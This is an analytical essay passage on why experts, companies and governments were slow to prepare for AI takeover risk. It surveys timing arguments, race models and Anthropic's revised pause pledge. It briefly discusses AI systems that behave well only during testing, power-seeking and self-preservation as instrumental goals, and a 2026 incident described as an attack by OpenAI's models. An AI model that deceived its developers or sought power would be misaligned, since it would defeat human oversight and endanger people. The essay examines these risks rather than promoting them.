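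This evidence concerns the size of the steps and cannot show how many remain. For that, Hanson relied on experienced researchers. He said almost all of them agreed that human-level AI was not close, and he put it at least a century away. He dismissed surveys in which researchers estimated forty or fifty years, because their answers changed with the wording. Their dates for when most people would lose their jobs were about twice as far off as their dates for when computers would be able to do almost everything. He was right to call this inconsistent, but the inconsistency doesn't show that the later date was correct.

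Hanson wanted a small group to think about AI risk in general terms, partly because somebody always has to ask whether the time has come to do more. He thought ten people might be enough and a hundred probably would be. He also suggested a tracking system to show when that time had come. His main complaint was that a much larger crowd of enthusiasts talked about AI risk and neglected other possible futures. He feared they would make the public stop listening, as he thought enthusiasts for space colonisation had done by announcing for fifty years that its time had come.

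He repeated his position in March 2023, after ChatGPT had alarmed many people. In Overcoming Bias' *AI Risk Again*, he wrote that it was still far too early to learn much about controlling future AI, and that he would rather work harder on controls once serious, concrete problems appeared. He now gave more weight to the harm caution could do. He argued that regulation inspired by nightmares had prevented most of nuclear power's potential benefits for seventy years, and that the same could happen to AI. He expected the shift to an AI-dominated economy to take about a decade, leaving plenty of time for ordinary testing to find faults.

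The LessWrong post *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* argued in reply that computer science can establish some things about an unprecedented future from first principles, even when historical trends cannot. That may be right, but nobody has derived the arrival date of advanced AI this way, and Hanson's argument for waiting depends mostly on that date.

### Garfinkel's doubts about the classic arguments

Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found the usual reasons for hurrying weak, though he did not think people should wait. He explained his criticisms in the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). By "classic" arguments he meant mainly those in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays.

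Garfinkel thought the arguments for AI risk relied too much on toy thought experiments and vague concepts, such as general intelligence and "optimisation power". They also often assumed an enormous jump in the abilities of a single system, which he saw no clear reason to expect. Another common claim was that a machine would get human preferences wrong because they are too subtle for anyone to state precisely. Garfinkel asked why preferences should be different from other things that nobody could specify precisely but engineers already trained machines to do, such as recognising faces and flying helicopters.

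Garfinkel also objected to how people argued for instrumental convergence on sub-goals such as self-preservation. They argued, roughly, that most of the goals an AI could have would lead it to behave dangerously. He replied that counting possible designs is a bad way to predict which one people will build, because that depends on whether the process that produces a technology favours safe versions. For example, if an aeroplane had ten windows that could each be open or closed, 1,023 of the 1,024 combinations would leave at least one open, yet aeroplanes fly with their windows shut.

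An engineer can see an open window, but a developer may not be able to tell a safe AI from one that only behaves well during testing. The process that produces an AI can favour safety only if developers can tell the difference. Garfinkel responded to worries of this kind by arguing that progress would probably be gradual. If AIs had a tendency to deceive their designers, people would see mild cases before extreme ones, and less important systems would fail in ways that did not destroy the world. He did not claim that this solved the problem, and he drew a comparison with climate change. People have long known that the climate is changing and have not done enough about it, but he thought they were still much better off than if it had changed overnight.

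Newer arguments seemed more plausible to him, but many amounted to a couple of recent blog posts. He would not have been comfortable using those alone to justify millions of dollars of spending and large numbers of career changes. He still supported expanding the AI safety field, which he thought was well ahead of most alternatives because it had some plausible ways of doing good and very few people working on it.

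A scientist or official who found the arguments of 2020 unconvincing therefore agreed with Garfinkel, who, according to Lempel and colleagues, had probably examined them as carefully as almost anyone in the world. But Garfinkel still thought the problem deserved work. His doubts also do little to explain what most elites did, because very few sceptical experts had studied the arguments closely enough to say where they failed.

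Garfinkel's doubts lasted for some time after the interview. According to *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to comment on the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's draft report on whether AI might seek power. In his comments, Garfinkel expected advanced AI later than Carlsmith did, remained sceptical of instrumental convergence as stated, and thought it might be easy in practice to select for AIs that do not seek power. By May 2023, when he talked to Hear This Idea (2023) about how his views had changed, he was acting director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). He is now its executive director, and GovAI's *Ben Garfinkel* page features a publication on having outsiders check whether AI companies follow their own safety frameworks.

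### The objection from present harms

Another reason regulators and campaigners could give for not concentrating on takeover was that AI was already harming people. AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions, made this case in a position paper by Loi and colleagues. They accept that long-term risks are serious, but object to AGI dominating the debate while existing systems discriminate against people and misinform voters.

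They argue that talk of superintelligence presents a political choice as inevitable. Once people assume it is coming, they ask how to align it with human values and stop asking whether anyone should build it. This criticism is fair to many AI companies but less fair to the people most worried about superintelligence, some of whom, like Representative Ansari, want to ban it.

Loi and colleagues also object to calculations that multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live, so that the result outweighs any harm to people alive today. They point out that the 1% comes from experts' opinions about something that has never happened, rather than from a counted frequency. They add that the calculation leaves out harms to dignity or justice because these are hard to express as numbers.

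They are right about the multiplication, but concern about extinction does not depend on it. A 1% chance of killing the roughly eight billion people now alive means 80 million deaths on average. The objection that nobody can verify the 1% is stronger. However, an official who ignores the risk is also relying on an unverified estimate that the chance is close to zero.

The paper's last argument, about who benefits, is that a company can fund research on distant catastrophes without threatening its own business. The company's profits are safe unless AI escapes control, in which case profits will no longer matter. According to the paper, Open Philanthropy has also spent $336 million on AI safety research focused on alignment, though the figure alone doesn't show that any of that money would otherwise have gone to reducing present harms.

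Work on present harms and work on catastrophic risks may compete less than critics suggest. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, told Wiblin in September 2025 that many measures against catastrophe would also make ordinary products more reliable and help with present harms, such as AI-assisted suicide among teenagers. The present-harms objection also applies only to some elites. It could justify a data protection agency giving little time to AI takeover, but not a company head neglecting both takeover and present harms.

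### Why some work has to start early

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord considered which kinds of work should be done early and which should wait. He began with an argument for waiting, which he called nearsightedness. Someone who spent a decade making self-improving AI safe might later learn that another risk was more serious, that policy mattered more than technical research, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. In any of these cases, she would have done more good by waiting until she understood the situation better.

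Several other effects favour starting early. A change of direction helps more the sooner it comes, and so does training, because people can use their new skills for longer. An hour spent early on recruiting people to a cause might well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has what Ord called serial depth, meaning each stage needs the results of the one before, so more staff cannot fully make up for a late start.

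Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while early work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much as later work. He had 25 to 35 years in mind, based on expert surveys of the time. He was least sure about serial depth, because the examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most. He allowed for some early technical research to find out whether the risk was credible and to win academic respect for the subject.

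On specific research, this is close to Hanson's view. They differ over building a field, which Hanson thought made sense only when the time needed to build it roughly matched the time left before people would need it. *Broad Timelines* (2026) offers some evidence about how long that takes. Ord recalls that ten years earlier he did not know what Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found the field of AI governance, meant by the term. He writes that the field now has hundreds of practitioners. If a field takes about a decade to build, Hanson's rule implies that anyone who expected human-level AI within twenty years should have started fairly soon, while someone who expected it in two hundred years could wait.

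Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, explained in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) why uncertainty about the date is a further reason to start. He compared work that would help if human-level AI came within twenty years with work that would help if it came in the fifty years after that. Nearly everyone then thought the later period more likely. But if AI came late, many other people would have time to work on the problem, while only those already around could help if it came soon.

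He assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the work done on it. Going from 10 to 20 years of research then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, so an extra year is worth about ten times as much when the total is 10 as when it is 100. In general, the value of a little more work is proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is the total work the problem will receive.

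He then collected estimates from colleagues at the institute.

| Comparison | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of AI coming soon, divided by probability of it coming later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Usefulness of present work on the "soon" problem, divided by its usefulness on the "later" one | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work the "later" problem will receive, divided by the total for the "soon" one | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
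| Work done so far on the "later" problem, divided by work so far on the "soon" one | 3 | 1 to 10 |

If work done today has no effect on how much others do, the answer is the product of the first three medians, 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3. Extra work on the "soon" problem is then about three times as valuable as extra work on the "later" one. Cotton-Barratt also considered the opposite extreme, in which early work attracts more work and effort grows exponentially. A 1% boost now then remains a 1% boost until people need the solution, so the long wait no longer reduces its effect. The answer becomes 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on the "later" problem about 1.5 times as valuable.

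These figures are much less precise than they look. The first calculation gives about 0.12 with the lowest estimate for every input and 153 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt hesitated to take the results at face value, and concluded mainly that neither kind of work was so much better that people should drop the other. He also assumed that AI safety was valuable, so his models give no reason to act to someone who thinks there is no danger.

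He noticed a reason why people might neglect the early scenario even if they believed in it. If AI has a 1% chance of coming soon, people who prepare for that will probably end up looking silly. It is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on work that will probably seem a waste afterwards.

### An illustration of when waiting wins

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what each side needs to believe. Suppose a unit of work done now yields 1. The same work saved until there is a clear warning yields *k*, because people will know better what to do, but only if enough time remains to use it, which has probability *q*. Waiting then yields *kq* on average, so it is better than acting now when *kq* is greater than 1. If *k* is 3, waiting is better when *q* is above one third.

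Hanson's and Garfinkel's arguments for gradual progress imply that *q* is high, while Yudkowsky's scenario of a sudden takeoff makes it almost zero. If early research is worth less than a tenth of later research, as Ord thought plausible, then *k* is above 10 and waiting can be the better choice even if the warning comes too late almost nine times in ten. But *q* also includes the chance that anyone acts on the warning, and Garfinkel's example of climate change suggests that chance is well below 1. False alarms could lower *q* further, as Hanson worried, because campaigners who exhaust the public's patience make people less likely to listen when the real warning comes.

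Serial work changes the result because there must be enough time left to finish every stage. Imagine a research programme with three two-year stages that must be done in order and are worth nothing until all three are complete. Each stage contributes a third of the value if done now, and three times as much if done after the warning. Suppose that when the warning comes, there is a 70% chance that at least two years remain, a 50% chance of at least four, and a 30% chance of at least six.

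| Stages done now | Stages left until the warning | Value if completed | Chance of completion | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 70% | 1.17 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.33 | 50% | 1.17 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 30% | 0.90 |

For a single two-year project, waiting would be worth 3 × 0.7, or 2.1, making it clearly the better choice. For the three-stage programme, leaving everything until the warning is the worst choice, and the best plans do one or two stages now and save the rest for after the warning. The table assumes that the early stages are useful. If people spend them on the wrong problem, the later stages will have nothing to build on, which is why Ord was unsure how much weight to give serial depth.

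### What recent progress has changed

Recent progress has most weakened the claim that advanced AI is too remote to prepare for. Ord cites Helen Toner's observation that "long" timelines once meant no sign of AGI within thirty years, which made any work on controlling it premature. Many people with long timelines now mean ten or twenty years. Hanson's timeline of a century remains possible, and Ord's 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years, with a median of 2038. But a policy of waiting has to make sense across that whole range, including the early years.

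In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a sceptic gave a good reply to appeals to uncertainty. Superintelligence could arrive in any of many decades, so the chance that it arrives in a particular one starts well below 1%, and anyone who claims a higher chance has to produce evidence. There is much more evidence now than the little available in 1972, but it is mixed. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reviews evidence that includes a mathematical breakthrough at OpenAI, but also AI that still struggles to run a business.

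Ball shows how an honest doubter might respond to such evidence. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate AI. A year later, impressed by models that could reason through problems step by step, he supported its successor, SB 53.

Hanson's demand for concrete systems with concrete faults is also a much weaker objection now. In 2023 he could say that chatbots were very unlike the broadly capable agents people feared, which would have their own plans and hidden intentions. The attack by OpenAI's models that came to light in July 2026 fell far short of a takeover, but it was a concrete control problem, and Hanson had said that people should work harder on controls when such problems appeared. McCarthy's view that AI systems were too primitive to be dangerous does not apply to these models.

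Garfinkel's criticisms have held up better. Modern chatbots often understand vague requests and unstated preferences well, so the old worry that a machine could never grasp what people want looks weaker. That doesn't show that a machine will act on what it understands. The attack was also the sort of smaller failure that he expected to come before any catastrophe. It is evidence against the idea that there would be no warning at all, but the time remaining may still be too short for work that must be done in sequence.

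Ord thinks the remaining uncertainty will probably last until transformative AI has almost arrived, when only crude responses will be possible. He compares a minister who picks whichever credible arrival date suits him to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord said he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months, though he thought a longer wait was more likely.

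But Ord thinks people working on AI safety may be making the opposite mistake by betting too heavily on an early date. In *Broad Timelines* he gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He sees about a one in five chance of transformative AI arriving before then, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. He also shares Hanson's fear of false alarms. Many people took *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world very soon, as a firm prediction. Ord expects some of them to dismiss the whole concern if 2027 passes without such a change.

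## The view that other goals came first

Some people expected advanced AI soon and accepted that it might be disastrous, but kept building it. This is not necessarily irrational, because people accept risks for money, knowledge or victory, and one person's choice may hardly affect a danger that everyone shares. If an engineer resigns from a company with a thousand staff, she gives up a good career, and the company probably builds much the same system a few weeks later. The excuse is weaker for the head of the company, who can change what the whole staff does.

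### Science and careers

In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped lead to modern AI, told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research. Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", according to Raffi Khatchadourian's New Yorker article *The Doomsday Invention* (2015). Hinton was openly putting curiosity first, though he thought at the time that human-level AI was many decades away and so did not see the danger as close.

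Career interests can have the same effect without anyone admitting it. A scientist builds a reputation mainly by making things work, and may have grants to protect, as Michie did in 1972.

Two surveys record the stated goals of people who were openly trying to build AGI. Baum's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017) identified 45 active projects. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which published the survey, Baum searched 11 earlier technical surveys, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings, two online lists and the web. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2020) also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 72 projects. It found that at least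 70 projects had been active in 2017, so most of the increase came from better searching.

In 2020, 38 projects stated humanitarian goals, such as curing disease or ending poverty, and 26 stated intellectual ones, with some stating both. Only three listed profit as a goal, although 45 belonged to for-profit companies. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted only explicit statements and warned that profit was probably a goal for more projects than the three that listed it.

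They also recorded how each project dealt with AGI safety. "Active" projects did dedicated work on it, "moderate" ones acknowledged the issue but did no such work, and "dismissive" ones argued that the concerns were misguided.

| Engagement with safety | 2017, projects in the first survey | 2017, with projects found later | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Moderate | 4 | 11 | 12 |
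| Dismissive | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| No information | 26 | 39 | 38 |
| Total | 45 | 70 | 72 |

Four of the 11 projects with purely intellectual goals had active or moderate engagement with safety, compared with 11 of the 20 with purely humanitarian goals. This fits the idea that curiosity makes people less cautious, but the numbers are small. Baum had stressed the difference between companies and universities in 2017, but by 2020 it was modest, with 19 of 42 purely corporate projects and five of 13 purely academic ones engaging with safety.

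Fitzgerald and colleagues may have been too harsh in thinking the results strongly suggested widespread neglect of safety. For more than half the projects, the researchers simply found nothing published on the subject. Of the 72 projects, 30 had about five full-time staff or fewer, and a hobbyist with no realistic prospect of building AGI has little to make safe. The surveys also didn't record when each project expected to succeed, and they included deep learning groups, which train large neural networks, only if those groups said they were aiming for AGI. DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the four largest projects, did say so, and both engaged with safety.

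### Profit

James Miller, the economist whom Muehlhauser quoted on military races, also told him that a chance of destroying the world could make a company easier to finance (Muehlhauser 2013, *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*). A company trying to build AGI might fail and lose its investors' money, succeed and make them rich, or cause what Miller called a "foom", a sudden explosion of machine intelligence that makes money worthless, perhaps by killing everyone.

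Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a 5% chance of multiplying an investment tenfold and a 95% chance of losing it all. An investor would get back half her money on average, so she invests elsewhere. Now suppose the company adopts a more dangerous plan that has the same 5% chance of success but a 95% chance of ending the world. A selfish investor should prefer this second plan, because in every future where money is still useful to her, the company has succeeded and she has ten times what she put in.

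Muehlhauser asked why an investor wouldn't refuse to fund the project. Miller answered that she should compare the chance of disaster if she invests with the chance if she doesn't. For most investors the difference is close to zero, because somebody else will supply the money or another company will try. But this argument only holds for small investors, because the project may well stop if a founder or a main backer withdraws.

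Miller first made the argument in a 2012 chapter, *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business*, which was published with a reply by Robin Hanson. Hanson accepted the logic but called the assumptions "quite extreme, and quite unlikely". Miller had imagined a single company building the whole system at once and remaking the world overnight, while Hanson expected many firms to each improve a small part of the product.

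Hanson also pointed out that the problem is worst in publicly traded companies, because share prices don't reflect futures in which money is worthless. Most private firms have a controlling shareholder in charge who would probably think about those futures too. Miller partly conceded, telling Muehlhauser that the history of technology supported Hanson and that his analysis was worthless to anyone who thought a foom sufficiently unlikely.

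Miller's reasoning can also support the opposite conclusion. In *Miller’s Singularity Rising*, a review of Miller's book, Hanson mentions Miller's argument that investment might dry up just before an intelligence explosion if people expect to gain or lose as much from it whether or not they have invested.

The ordinary profit motive does not depend on any of these assumptions. A company can earn money from each improved model long before anyone builds AGI, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who own no shares in the company. The gradually developing industry that Hanson describes would have this problem too.

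### Getting there before a rival

*Elites and AI* quotes Miller's argument about a different incentive, the one facing rival militaries. In his example of the United States and China, moving quickly makes a disaster more likely but improves a country's chance of coming first.

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) puts this reasoning into a simple model. Whichever country builds AGI first receives a benefit *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit *B*. If both go at the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the cautious country comes first with probability *x*, below one half. If either country races, both lose *c* because of the extra danger.

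In this example, the invented values are 100 for *A*, 20 for *B*, 0.2 for *x* and 10 for *c*. Each cell of the table lists the American payoff first.

| | China is cautious | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US is cautious** | 60, 60 | 26, 74 |
| **US races** | 74, 26 | 50, 50 |

If China is cautious, the United States gets 74 by racing and 60 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 50 by racing and 26 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for the United States whatever China does, and the same is true for China. In this prisoner's dilemma, both countries race and get 50, although each would get 60 if both held back.

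Racing against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, so it is worth doing when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Here the left side is 0.3 × 80, or 24. If the danger subtracts 30 instead of 10, a country that races against a cautious rival gets 54, less than the 60 it would get if both were cautious, so neither wants to race first. But each should still race if it expects the other to, since racing would yield 30 and holding back only 6. The countries now have a problem of trust, which inspections could solve by letting each see what the other is doing.

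Hanson was objecting to Miller's company, not to this game, although Muehlhauser quoted him after describing both. The objection also bears on the game. If progress comes in small steps and the loser catches up quickly, second place is worth nearly as much as first. Raising *B* from 20 to 80 while keeping *c* at 10 cuts the temptation to race from 24 to 6, which makes mutual caution stable. However, gradual progress may also make racing less dangerous, and if *c* falls below 6, the countries will race again.

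The model also implies that expecting AI soon can make people less careful. Abraham and colleagues consider a version in which the countries choose again each round until one builds AGI. If that is likely to take many rounds, a country that cheats on an agreement can expect its rival to retaliate for a long time, and caution may also bring steadier returns. If AGI is likely to arrive next round, there is little time for retaliation or steadier returns to matter. A leader who becomes convinced that AI is close might therefore race harder, contrary to what safety advocates would hope.

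The LessWrong post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* considers a choice between building superintelligent AI and not building it. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the harm if the winner loses control of its AI, and *q* the chance of that happening. If its rival has stopped, a country gains from building only if (1 − *q*)*W* is greater than *qD*, which means *q* must be below *W*/(*W* + *D*). If losing control is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%.

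Amodei and Musk have both put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more. By their own estimates, they might do better to stop if their rivals did too, depending on how much they value winning. One reader replied that a leader who expects AI to save him from ageing and death may think winning would be nearly as good as a catastrophe would be bad.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if a country faces the same chance of ruin whether or not it joins the race, waiting gives it no protection and it may as well try to win. Even if it fully weighs its own ruin, it ignores the other country's, so it launches its AI earlier than would be best for both. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from similar assumptions but concludes that states have good reason to cooperate. It assumes that AI would give one side a decisive military advantage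 and that states care most about surviving. Under those assumptions, a race could provoke a war between great powers as well as a loss of control over AI.

Both models treat the players as evenly matched, but real competitors seldom are. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) distinguishes a frontrunner, which has room to pause, from a laggard, which is tempted to cut corners to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found mainly that falling behind led players to make unsafe choices. Under the experiment's rules, two players who always chose safety could each expect a total payoff of 59, while two who never did could each expect 68, reduced by their chance of losing everything. Mutual caution was therefore better only if that chance was above about 13%. People may behave differently when their lives are at stake.

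The military race was still hypothetical when Miller described it. In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues found no public sign that any military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, though they could have missed secret programmes. They also found that American groups were involved in six of the nine projects with a Chinese connection. By 2025 the White House was promoting American leadership in AI, and Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, was urging the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI.

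### Accepting replacement

A few prominent people have said it might not be so bad if machines replaced humanity. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards by trial and error, as saying in 2023 that AI could displace people from existence and that "we should not resist succession". In a 2015 talk, he asked whether it was so bad that humans were not the final form of intelligent life. He told the magazine's reporter that biological extinction was not the point, because understanding and consciousness could "go on without meat humans".

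Larry Page, Google's other co-founder, has reportedly called superintelligent AI the next step in evolution and dismissed efforts to protect humanity from it as "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense". These remarks are second-hand, and Musk, who has repeated the "speciesist" story, had fallen out with Page over AI. They are therefore weaker evidence of Page's views than Sutton's own words are of Sutton's.

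Someone with Sutton's view can expect AI soon, think it may end the human species, and see no reason to slow down. His argument is about what deserves to survive. If a mind's value lies in its understanding and experience, the material it is made of shouldn't matter, and people already accept that their children will replace them. Moravec also wanted to hurry, but partly because he thought a more capable culture would survive disasters better.

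The argument assumes that the machines will be worthy successors to humanity, but a system could be clever enough to take over and still have no conscious experience, or it could spend its existence on some pointless goal. Even if the successors were admirable, that would not entitle a few researchers to risk the lives of eight billion people who have not agreed to be replaced.

This view probably explains little of the general neglect. Only five of the 72 projects in the 2020 survey stated "transhumanist" goals, meaning that they aimed to build AGI to benefit advanced biological or mechanical beings, perhaps including the AGI itself. But some people may hold the view without saying so, and one company founder can matter more than dozens of small projects.

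### Worried founders

People who warned about AI helped found three leading AI companies. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, said in a 2011 interview on LessWrong that AI was his number one risk for the century. Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he co-founded OpenAI that December. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021, with safety as its stated purpose.

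Their main justification is that somebody will build advanced AI anyway, so careful people should be at the frontier when it happens. Altman said roughly this in a May 2015 email to Musk, made public through their later lawsuit. He doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Anthropic describes its position as a bet that it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. A company at the frontier can study the most capable systems, show rivals that precautions are practical, and speak to governments with some authority.

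Critics reply that worry about AI brought more people and money into the race. Gregory's *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence* describes an email that Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's leaders, sent to Musk in July 2017. Musk was funding OpenAI at the time. Sutskever wrote that the world was not prepared for coming changes in capability, and proposed to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". Less than a week later, Musk told American governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation and asked them to regulate it.

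Musk may have been sincere. In the race game, a country can prefer mutual caution, ask for a referee, and still race until one appears. OpenAI was meant to reduce the danger from Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they distrusted its direction, but each new company gave the existing ones another competitor.

An invented example shows how a careful newcomer could either lower or raise the overall risk. Suppose every existing company has a 20% chance of causing a disaster if it gets to AGI first, and the newcomer has a 10% chance. The newcomer also has a one in four chance of getting there first. If nobody else changes their behaviour, the overall risk falls from 20% to 17.5%. But if the others hurry because of the newcomer, a rise in their risk of a little over three percentage points is enough to cancel the benefit. If their risk rises to 24%, the overall risk becomes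 20.5%, slightly higher than before the newcomer joined.

Nobody knows the real numbers. In the founders' favour, Google was already spending heavily on AI before OpenAI existed, and Fitzgerald and colleagues noted in 2020 that DeepMind and OpenAI were working together on AGI safety. But OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 clearly made its competitors hurry. The people who argued that AI was coming anyway also helped to bring it closer, which made their argument more convincing.

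### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once offered a way to check the founders' reasoning. In it, the company pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the models it was building. Such a pledge matters because a careful company that never pauses, whatever the danger, may end up acting much like a careless one.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic said that if one developer stopped while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could be less safe. The new policy relies instead on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

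The explanation makes sense within the game. In the table, a country that holds back against a racing rival gets 26 instead of 50, and its restraint does nothing to reduce the danger. If Anthropic is safer than its rivals, its withdrawal might even increase the danger. But Anthropic already had determined rivals when it made the original pledge, so it needs to explain what it has learned since. It could reasonably say that it had hoped other companies or governments would adopt similar limits, and that too few did.

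One would also expect the same change from a company that had decided it would lose too much by keeping its promise. Under the new condition, Anthropic would be expected to stop only when it had relatively little to lose by stopping. A credible promise to pause has some value even if nobody else has made one, because in the version of the game that depends on trust, each side holds back only if it believes the other will. By withdrawing its promise, Anthropic gave its rivals less reason to believe it would hold back.

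So the rewrite counts against people who supported Anthropic because it had promised to stop, but much less against those who supported it for its safety research or its influence on the industry. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer of 2026, so the rewrite didn't mean that the company would never stop anything.

### Telling strategy from rationalisation

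Public statements of concern can't show whether a founder is following a sincere strategy or making excuses. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Signing required little of them, and someone who mainly wanted to win could have signed it too.

Support for regulation is better evidence, but a company that asks for rules binding everyone may only be protecting itself, since even an entirely selfish player in a prisoner's dilemma prefers mutual caution to a mutual race. It may also hope that the rules will burden smaller competitors more. Opposition to regulation would be more informative. If a company says that only competition prevents it from slowing down, and then lobbies against a workable rule that would slow all its competitors equally, competition was not its real reason.

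How a company uses a lead is stronger evidence of its goals. If it is at the frontier to make AI safer, it should use some of a comfortable lead for testing and safeguards, even if it loses revenue. If it instead uses each lead to build a bigger one, it is behaving as though winning were the goal. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to see its internal schedules and how it divides its computing power between safety and other work, because a company can call almost any research "safety".

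Founders could also say in advance what would persuade them that joining the race was a mistake. They might name a level of risk, or evidence that their own releases were making rivals less careful, and let someone outside the company judge whether that condition had been met. Anthropic's old pledge did part of this. If a company changes the condition each time it is close to being met, rationalisation becomes the more likely explanation, though one revision does not establish a pattern.

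Private records from the time of a decision can also help. Altman's 2015 email shows that he made the argument about Google before OpenAI existed, so he didn't invent it afterwards to defend a profitable company. It doesn't show that the argument was his main motive. A founder may sincerely believe that the world is safer with him in the race, and wanting to win may make that easier to believe.

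## The view that the danger was too unfamiliar to take seriously

Most AI researchers have no company to run and no rival country to beat, so competition explains less about them than about founders. They may have neglected safety because a machine takeover never felt real to them. Similarly, a homeowner whose street flooded last winter buys insurance, while a neighbour with the same risk never gets round to it. Both might estimate the same odds of a flood, but the neighbour thinks about floods only when asked.

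Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave this kind of explanation for researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI that trains programs on data. In *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML* (2022), he argued that researchers who became worried about AGI seldom told their colleagues. He thought there were plenty of good introductions to the subject, but many people had never heard the argument in any detail. In a later essay he added that few researchers seemed confident AI would go well, and that they more often assumed things would be fine unless somebody produced overwhelming evidence to the contrary.

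### No disaster to remember

People judge a danger partly by whether they can recall something like it. Nuclear engineers remember Chernobyl, but until recently AI researchers had seen little that resembled a machine escaping control. Bensinger noticed AI researchers treating AGI as the same sort of thing as AlphaGo, though few would have defended the comparison if asked. The fact that AlphaGo never hurt anyone is reassuring only if later systems resemble it.

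Extinction is also hard to picture. Bensinger quotes Yudkowsky's observation that people who would be horrified by a plan to destroy Paris can discuss human extinction with perfect calm.

Biology suggests that a field can take precautions without first suffering a disaster. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to limit certain genetic engineering experiments, which had not yet harmed anyone. Bensinger regards Asilomar as a rare exception. One of his readers suggested that a better example was the case of He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who went to prison for three years after editing the genes of human embryos. Other scientists had strong norms against such work, even though it had never caused a catastrophe. But biologists were already used to thinking about dangerous organisms, while computer scientists had no similar habit.

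AI experts do predict catastrophes of more familiar kinds. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 risks and gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. A financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so these answers are weak evidence about extinction, but they suggest that experts are willing to forecast disasters they can picture.

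### Arguments that sound like science fiction

Bensinger thought AI researchers were in a bind because they wanted their work to sound both important and respectable. He saw no way to describe the future of AI accurately and concretely "without sounding like a sci-fi weirdo". Researchers therefore talked about vague goals such as curing cancer, or said that the great changes would come "someday".

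Some experts in Field's 2025 survey also had films in mind. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one named the idea of AI becoming conscious and trying to eliminate humans "like many movies". Most safety researchers would agree, since their arguments don't require consciousness, so rejecting the film version doesn't amount to rejecting those arguments. Another respondent complained that the passage Field had given him contained no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Rewriting the passage in a drier style wouldn't answer the complaint about evidence.

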